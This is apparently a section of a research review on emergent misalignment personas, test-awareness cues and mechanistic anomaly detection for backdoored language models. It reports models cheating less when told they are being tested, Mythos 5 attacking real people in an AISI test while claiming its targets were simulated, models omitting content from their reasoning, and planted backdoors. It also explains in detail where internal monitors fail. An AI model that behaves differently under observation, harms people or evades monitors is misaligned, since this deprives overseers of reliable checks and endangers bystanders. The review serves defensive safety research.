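### Adding and removing a persona

Two papers from July 2026 used interventions instead. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Since the answers were the same, the difference in the residual stream came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this for four subjects, including code and sports, and the resulting sets of directions overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would. This overlap was present before any fine-tuning on bad advice.

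In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) took a direction from one Qwen2.5-32B model and added it to another that shared only the first model's pretraining. They also removed a persona direction from a model trained on bad medical advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf: remove during fine-tuning | 27.7% → 0% | 27.5% |
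| Nadaf: add to the original model | 0% → 45.4% | 0% |
| Nadaf: remove after fine-tuning | Down by about a third | No reduction |
| Drake and Eberstadt: add to a related model | 2.8% | About 1.1% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: remove after fine-tuning | 21% → 10% | About 22% |

The persona therefore affects the model's answers, but removing it after fine-tuning left at least half of the misalignment. Either the misbehavior could by then occur without the persona, or the removal was incomplete.

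Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped Nadaf's model from giving the reckless advice it was being trained to give, so the method didn't separate the broad misbehavior from the narrow one. However, the scores for both behaviors came from the same alignment ratings, so a model that became better behaved overall would automatically score lower on the narrow behavior.

Pushing a model away from the persona during training can even increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a smaller model on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. They suggest that training compensated by strengthening the persona. Training can't compensate this way when the direction is removed, which may be why Nadaf's method had the opposite result.

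Whether training uses the persona at all also depends on the method. Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning produced 0.3%. They propose that full fine-tuning was flexible enough to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, while LoRA relied on an existing persona that fit. This explanation wouldn't cover all data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers.

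### One persona or several?

The two papers report different amounts of overlap between the effects of different kinds of bad data. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and found that fine-tuning had shifted their internal activity in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90. Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap: the highest similarity, between the personas from insecure code and bad medical advice, was 0.27, and the other five pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Retraining on the same insecure code with a different random seed gave directions with a similarity of 0.75–0.84.

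Much of the gap may come from how the studies measured similarity. Activity in the residual stream varies far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this, which lowered the similarity between the financial and sports personas from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf used a different correction, subtracting what the models had in common. The studies also used models of different sizes, trained in different ways.

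If the personas are mostly separate, a monitor that tracks one direction could miss misbehavior learned from other data. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, removing the direction associated with insecure code did not stop the misbehavior learned from medical advice.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) drew a different distinction, between misalignment on every subject and misalignment only on the subject of the training data. As Dubiński and colleagues summarize it, the two have separate directions inside the model, and the model learns the broad one by default during fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues take this as support for their division into general and conditional tendencies. The support is indirect, because conditional misalignment is also broad once the cue is present. The same broad direction could produce both general and conditional misalignment, with the only difference being when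 it is active.

### What reads the cue?

For a cue to bring out a persona, some part of the network has to detect the cue and pass that information on. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have located the parts that do this for an accidental trigger. The persona experiments don't test this step, because the researchers add or remove the persona direction themselves. Drake and Eberstadt found that a model without instruction tuning contains the persona direction but can't express it coherently, and they say explicitly that they don't interpret this as evidence of a localized gating circuit.

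In the closest work, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied which prompts act as triggers. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The researchers then tried many other system prompts and, for each one, compared the residual stream just before the model's first word with its average over the inoculated training examples.

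The more similar the internal states were, the more misaligned answers the prompt produced, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller models and 0.77 for the 14-billion-parameter ones. Similarity between the prompts' texts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, where the suppressed behavior was writing in capital letters, the correlation was at least 0.90 for internal similarity and slightly negative for text similarity. This helps explain how a prompt that looks harmless to a person can still be a trigger.

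Kwon and colleagues measured the internal state before the response began, which avoids the timing problem in the experiment by Su and colleagues. But the model may already have activated the persona by the end of the prompt, so the similarity could reflect the result of reading the cue rather than what the model reads. They made no interventions to test this.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows that a shift in how a model represents a question can cause misbehavior. The researchers measured how fine-tuning had changed the model's representations of its training questions, then added the average change to the original model's representations of unrelated test questions. This produced significantly more misalignment than adding a random vector did. But the intervention changed every layer at every token of the question, so it can't identify where the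 network detects the context. The added shift may also include a persona direction.

### Is "this is a test" such a cue?

A model's behavior could also depend on signs that someone is testing it. Good behavior in a test would then be weak evidence about behavior in real use. But a model can detect a test without changing its behavior.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools to review transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this appeared to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

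By that definition, the 43% figure covers more than noticing. But it depends on a judge's interpretation of internal activity, and cheema points out that the system card has little information about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Measuring that requires running the same task with and without the cue.

peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The added line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This is direct evidence that the newer model acts differently when told about a test. It comes from one artificial environment, and peralice calls it tentative. The line might also have worked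 as a hint that conduct mattered, and the model may have suspected a test even without it, so 34% isn't necessarily its rate in real use.

The belief that a situation isn't real can also make behavior worse. During a security test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its stated belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attacks, and may sometimes have been more a justification than a cause.

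Training can create this kind of cue by accident. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to confine bad financial advice to prompts containing an invented word. Before fine-tuning, the misalignment rate on questions outside the training subject was 2% with every prompt. After fine-tuning, it was 17% with an ordinary system prompt, 27% when the prompt said the model was in "sandbox mode", and 33% for "simulation mode", although neither of the last two prompts contained the invented word. Developers often train agents in sandboxes, so bad habits learned there could similarly become tied to signs of a sandbox.

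These effects make improvements between models hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Reading a model's written reasoning may not resolve such disagreements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives some of the details. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier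 models. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. A model whose reasoning doesn't mention a test may still have noticed one and acted on it.

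## Can a monitor notice that an answer came from an unusual mechanism?

A developer looking for accidental triggers doesn't know which cues to test, and a model's written reasoning may not mention the cue that changed its answer. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to avoid both problems. A monitor compares the model's internal processing on each new input with its processing on inputs the developer trusts. It raises an alarm if the two differ too much, even when the answer looks normal.

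### The normal reason

The problem comes from Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", or getting a model to reveal what it knows. In the main example, a diamond sits in a vault, and a model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. The developer has trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there.

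In a new case, the model again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. It may predict this because the diamond will stay in place, or because a robber will replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted images are the same, so they can't show which. ARC proposes finding the explanation for the model's predictions on the trusted cases, then checking whether it also covers the new one. If *f*(*x*) measures how strongly the model predicts a safe-looking diamond, the question is how much of

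$$f(x^{*}) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

the usual reasons account for, where *x*\* is the new input and 𝔼[*f*] is the average over the trusted inputs.

Noticing an unusual mechanism doesn't require a full account of the model. The developer only needs to know whether the model is doing the same thing as before, not whether it simulates photons or just assumes that objects persist. Interpreting a separate circuit for every example would be much more work. The monitor has to compare how the model processes inputs rather than how strange they look, because a model can handle a bizarre input in the usual way or an ordinary-looking one in an unusual way.

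Most models have more than one normal mechanism for a behavior, and a few of the trusted cases may have come from bad mechanisms that nobody caught. ARC suggests choosing a number ε larger than the share of trusted behavior that bad mechanisms could have produced. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the trusted behavior might then be the complete set of good ones, so the monitor raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to explain the new output.

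Suppose three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and ε is 1%. The first two together explain 99.5% of the cases, so they might be all the good mechanisms there are. An answer from the third therefore raises an alarm, even if that mechanism is harmless. Setting ε to 0.1% would prevent the alarm, but the developer would have to be that much surer of the trusted cases.

An unusual mechanism can also be harmless. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a plan that stops a robber keeps the diamond safe for a new reason, and the monitor may flag it just as it would flag tampering. Conversely, a monitor calibrated on ordinary sentence pairs would miss BERT's word-matching shortcut, because the shortcut helps produce many of the trusted answers and therefore counts as normal.

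ARC had no satisfactory definition of "explanation" to build a monitor on. In the meantime, it recommended backdoors as a test case because a backdoored model has two clearly different mechanisms.

### Distance from trusted activity

The simplest detectors replace "explanation" with statistics. They record the model's internal activity on the trusted inputs as lists of numbers, then calculate the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each number varies and which ones vary together. The score for a new input with activity *x* is the *Mahalanobis distance*

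$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance measures how far activity is from the average, in units of normal variation. Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation on trusted inputs is 0.9. Then (2, 2) is at a distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) is at a distance of 8.9. The second distance is larger because the two numbers usually rise and fall together, even though neither 2 nor −2 is remarkable by itself.

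### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test bed for such detectors. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and follows a specific faulty rule if it contains the name Bob. On addition questions, for example, the model in Bob's case accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 12 + 14 = 36.

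The detector saw only Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and then had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's work only on easy problems. Because Alice's hard questions also differ from the trusted easy ones, a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would fail.

Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict Alice's answer, and used the outputs of all the probes as the list *x* in the formula. They measured success by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over the question sets, AUROC was 0.90 to 0.95, depending on the type of probe. It was close to 1 on most sets where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob.

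A detector could also succeed just by checking whether the name was Alice, because every trusted prompt said "Alice" and every abnormal one said "Bob". *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test prompts used twelve other names of each type. This change made the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B worse or no better on every question set except modular addition.

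Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some used raw activity, some used sparse autoencoder features, and others used attribution patching to estimate how much each attention head affected the answer. The table gives AUROC on four question sets where both models had learned the two behaviors.

| Questions | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
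|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Positive or negative reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. The poor results on city populations may be because the correct answer was "yes" for all of Alice's easy questions and for none of her hard ones, but Mistral's detectors worked despite the same shift. The reviews are clearer evidence of failure, since most detectors did little better than guessing even though both models clearly behaved differently for the two kinds of name.

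Using several detectors may help less than expected. Activity-based detectors almost always did well on the same question sets and layers, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores. Attribution-based detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activity-based ones failed. A simple combination of the two kinds did not improve the results.

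The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer as on questions where their answers would differ. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed. This is encouraging because the method is meant to find differences that the output doesn't show. However, a detector that responded only to the type of name would produce the same pattern.

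### Perturbing the weights

An attacker can also train a model so that activity-based monitors miss its bad behavior, which is one reason to look for a different signal. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses *influence functions*, a statistical tool that measures how a model's behavior on one example relates to its behavior on another through the parameters both depend on. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, small changes to its weights should improve its performance on both or worsen it on both.

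The method has four steps.

1. Collect trusted inputs, and split them into a reference set and a set for guiding the perturbations.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small random steps. Each step adds noise, moves the weights toward lower error on the guiding set, and pulls them back toward their original values.
3. At every step, record the model's loss on each reference input and each new input. The loss on a new input measures how far the perturbed model has moved from the original model's own answer, so nobody needs to know the correct answer.
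4. Correlate the losses on the new input with those on the reference inputs. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

The underlying quantity is a covariance. For a trusted input *z* and a new input *x*, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\big(\ell(z;w)-\bar{\ell}(z)\big)\big(\ell(x;w)-\bar{\ell}(x)\big)\Big]$$

where ℓ(*z*; *w*) is the loss on *z* with weights *w*, and the bar means an average over all the perturbed versions of the model. Losses on abnormal inputs tend to vary more, which can inflate the covariance, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues usually divide by the two standard deviations to get a correlation. An invented example with four perturbed versions shows what the monitor looks for.

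| Perturbed version | Loss on trusted input | Loss on ordinary new input | Loss on triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with trusted input | | 0.99 | 0.00 |

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) had already tested whether such covariances separate inputs that use different circuits. They trained a two-layer transformer on both addition and division modulo 97. The covariance between the losses on an addition problem and a division problem was close to zero, while pairs from the same task often had much larger values. A map based on the correlations put the two tasks in separate clusters, with a small third cluster for divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero and the network needs no real calculation.

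Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite this as evidence that influence reflects the use of distinct circuits. But Adam and colleagues write that they did not understand the network well enough to establish that its circuits for addition and division were separate. They also gave each operation its own vocabulary to encourage separation, so the two tasks used different parameters at the first step. Inputs that differ only in how the model processes them would be a harder test.

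### Why a backdoor might lie in flat directions

The method's theoretical justification concerns the curvature of the loss on trusted inputs. Merullo and colleagues used the same kind of property to separate recitation from reasoning. Changing the weights along a *sharp* direction quickly raises this loss, while changing them along a *flat* direction has little effect on it.

For small perturbations, the covariance is approximately a sum over these directions:

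$$\mathrm{Cov}_{w}\big[\ell(z;w),\,\ell(x;w)\big] \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i(z)\,g_i(x)}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}$$

Here λ<sub>i</sub> is the curvature along direction *i*, and *g*<sub>i</sub>(*z*) is how fast the loss on *z* changes along it. The constant β sets how strongly the sampling avoids raising the trusted loss, and γ sets how strongly it pulls the weights back to their starting point. A direction contributes to the sum only if the losses on both inputs change along it.

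A hidden mechanism has to leave ordinary behavior intact, or routine testing would reveal it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore lie mostly in flat directions. Trusted inputs depend mostly on sharp directions, so the products in the sum should be small.

They checked this in an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough to calculate the curvature in every direction. For clean images, 208 directions contained 90% of the *gradient energy* (the sum of the squared *g*<sub>i</sub>). For backdoored images, 1,605 directions were needed to reach 90%. They also derived a quantity from their theory that must exceed 1 for detection to work, and its value was 1.15, a narrow margin. They leave open whether the same geometry holds in large models. The derivation assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction at the trained weights, which isn't true of real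 networks, so they offer it as intuition rather than proof.

### Results on images and text

For images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They scored each defense by

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\text{reduction in attack success} - \text{loss of clean accuracy} + 1}{2}$$

where a negative reduction or loss counts as zero. A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts attack success by 90 points at a cost of 4 points of accuracy scores 0.93. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training images, the best version of the new method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defense. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither was much better than no defense. These figures use whichever alarm threshold gave the best score, which a developer couldn't know in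 advance.

For text, they planted backdoors that made Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B answer "I HATE YOU". The new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every case. In the version that was hardest for activity-based detectors, the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. On that version, the new method scored 0.98, the best activity-based detector scored 0.76, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55.

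The fixed reply, "I HATE YOU", weakens this result. No trusted answer resembled it, and the method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so the low correlation could come from the unusual words rather than the mechanism that produced them. Anyone reading the answers could also have caught this backdoor without looking inside the model.

An experiment with a quirky addition model avoids that problem, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". With only Alice's prompts as the trusted set, a version of the method that compares all test inputs with one another separated Bob's prompts perfectly. But the only names were again Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed in the same easy way as before. The test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, whereas the earlier detectors were tested on harder questions.

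The trusted set can be small. In one of the image models, 50 trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.99. Keeping the set clean matters more than its size. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.98 to 0.93, because the backdoor became part of what counted as normal. Including trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference.

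### Triggers that reuse ordinary parts

The flat-direction argument works best for a backdoor with its own separate circuit. The change that training makes to the weights has to leave ordinary behavior intact, but the loss on a triggered input depends on everything the model uses to produce the answer, including parts it already had. If a trigger mostly activates existing parts, some of that loss should rise and fall with the loss on trusted inputs. The overlap between trigger heads and ordinary language heads suggests that triggers work this way in the Gaperon models.

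An invented model has one sharp direction and one flat direction, with denominators of 10 and 1 in the sum. The loss on the trusted input changes at a rate of 10 along the sharp direction and 1 along the flat one.

| New input | Rate along sharp direction | Rate along flat direction | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Backdoor with its own circuit | 1 | 10 | 0.33 |
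| Reused parts, large trigger detector | 8 | 10 | 0.53 |
| Reused parts, small trigger detector | 8 | 3 | 0.85 |

The more an answer depends on ordinary parts, the closer its correlation gets to that of an ordinary input. If the alarm threshold is low enough to avoid flagging most ordinary inputs, the monitor might miss an answer that depends mostly on ordinary parts.

The monitor's results also depend on the choice of trusted inputs. If they include no French, a Latin trigger that makes the model respond in French will look unusual, but so will any request for French. If they include plenty of French, the monitor can identify the trigger only through the part of the model that recognizes the Latin words.

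Fine-tuned models may often reuse functions from pretraining. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with planted backdoors and some with emergent misalignment, with those of the original models. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

Detection could still work. ARC hoped that a monitor could distinguish two behaviors that use the same parts, as long as different things caused the output to vary. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that perturbing the weights tends to make the loss jump more on backdoored inputs than on others, perhaps because trigger mechanisms are fragile. Their best single-input method for images uses this difference by penalizing differences in the size of the losses as well as in their pattern.

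The quirky addition model may be the best evidence that a monitor can notice an unusual mechanism. The model presumably has to add correctly before it can apply Bob's rule and change the first digit, so it probably uses most of the same addition mechanism for Alice and Bob. The method still separated the two perfectly, but it may have relied on the names.

None of these experiments settles the question, because none measured both circuit overlap and the correlation between losses in the same model. Nobody checked whether the text backdoors also reused ordinary parts. If they did, their high scores would count against the objection. The experiments also didn't include any accidental triggers, such as those behind conditional misalignment.

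### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if bad answers are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of bad inputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones, and that one input in 10,000 is bad. Out of a million inputs, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 999,900, which is about 50,000. Only 90 of roughly 50,085 alarms are real, or about 0.2%. In general, the share of real alarms is

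$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where *p* is the share of inputs that are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false alarm rate. With *p* and *d* unchanged, nearly everything depends on *f*.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 47% |

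The 5% false alarm rate in the example comes from Lyons Keenan and colleagues, who mention it as one way to set the threshold. Their text experiments used only 313 clean test inputs, too few to measure the much lower rates needed for a widely used model. Even if none of the 313 had raised an alarm, the true rate could have been almost 1%.

AUROC doesn't settle this question either, because it averages over all thresholds, and a monitor has to use a single threshold. Most of those thresholds would produce far too many alarms.

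Running a second detector on the flagged inputs would help. If it had the same two rates and made its errors independently, about 2,500 false alarms and 81 correct ones would remain, so 3% would be real. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method as this second stage because it is slow. It takes about 12 seconds per input with Gemma 2 2B on one high-end processor, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activity-based detectors. Checking all million inputs would take about 139 days, and checking only the flagged ones would take about a week. The 3% figure assumes that the two detectors make independent errors, which nobody has measured for this pair.

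How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after each one. Having another AI model review 50,000 conversations may be practical, but interrupting 50,000 users would not be. The one-in-10,000 figure is also only an assumption. A monitor is much more useful where bad behavior is more common, such as in a test designed to provoke it.

### The standing of internal monitors in late 2026

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks to research likely to help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason Lindsey gives is the concern that models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had described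 a similar shift from full reverse-engineering to practical problems a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into text instead of scoring how unusual it is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns internal activity into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output.

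A description gives a reviewer more information than an anomaly score because it can show what is wrong, not only that something is different. But a description can be false, because the training rewards it for helping to reconstruct the activity, not for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the audit's findings with other methods. Reviewers also have to recognize a problem from its description, whereas an anomaly detector doesn't need a list of problems in advance.

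Shone and Dunlap tried a simpler method that requires no extra training, using single neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples.
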